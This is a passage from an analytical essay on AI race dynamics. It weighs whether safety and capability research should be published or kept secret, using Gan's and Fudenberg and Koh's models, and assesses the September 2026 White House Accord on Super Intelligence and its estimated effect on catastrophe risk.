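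That conclusion depends on having only one developer. Its rival is just a deadline and does not respond. In a real race, a developer could label ordinary capability research as safety, collect the credit and pull ahead. Gan recognises that enforcement would require a meaningful distinction between the two, and human feedback shows how hard that would be to draw. A regulator might have to measure how a project changed the model instead of relying on the developer's label.

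### What this implies for openness

The case for publishing safety research is fairly strong. Publishing lowers S for every developer that wants to use the method, including those in countries that a private agreement would not reach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals also find it easier to hold back if pooled findings speed up safety research.

The objections apply to particular kinds of research more than to openness in general. Details of how to defeat safeguards help attackers, and a method that mainly improves capability may shorten C more than S. Developers may also do less research if they can't keep the results, a problem that calls for public or shared funding rather than secrecy. Publication has little effect on developers that don't want the method. If an unwilling developer takes 12 months to adopt a safeguard it could read about on the first day, publishing sooner would not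 help.

Closed capability research is harder to judge. If m and S stay the same, each extra month a follower needs to gain a dangerous ability cuts one month from the time it has that ability without the safeguard. Secrecy may also limit the number of developers at the frontier. In Gan's model, having two developers instead of three lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, though doubling the productivity of safety research would lower it further, to 44%.

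The case against secrecy is that it makes a lead more valuable, and the value of a lead drives the race in Gan's model. Secrecy also doesn't stop capability from reaching followers through job moves, conversation and distillation, often without the safeguards. Full publication would remove the reward for leading, but no developer could count on its rivals, especially foreign ones, to publish everything. A more realistic compromise is to keep dangerous methods private but disclose how capable the internal models are, which would address Fudenberg and Koh's concern without helping followers much.

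### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that formalises self-regulation after an alarming run of safety failures. Trump called the pact "morally binding".

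Gan describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team makes sure these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and a board committee independent of management reviews the findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. The accord has no penalties, though according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

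Supporters can fairly say the accord creates routines that did not exist across the industry before. Regular meetings could spread tacit knowledge about testing among the signatories, and auditors who work for several companies could carry good practice from one to another. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

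Gan's main criticism is that the accord does not limit speed, so each developer still gains as much as before by going faster. The accord does not require developers to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power. Even if it led them all to do so, racing developers would raise capability research to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.

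A voluntary promise to go slower would not solve this. If one developer slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would be 57%. These figures depend on the same assumed inputs as before, and Gan's model does not measure how well audits work. The model gives reason to doubt that the accord's safety controls will slow anyone down, but not to dismiss them, because a fall from 75% to 54% would be large.

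The accord does not require the companies to disclose what the auditors find, but it might do more if they did. Rivals would learn sooner how capable each other's internal models were, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. All six signatories are American, so their meetings will shorten S for a Chinese developer only if they publish the standards they agree on.
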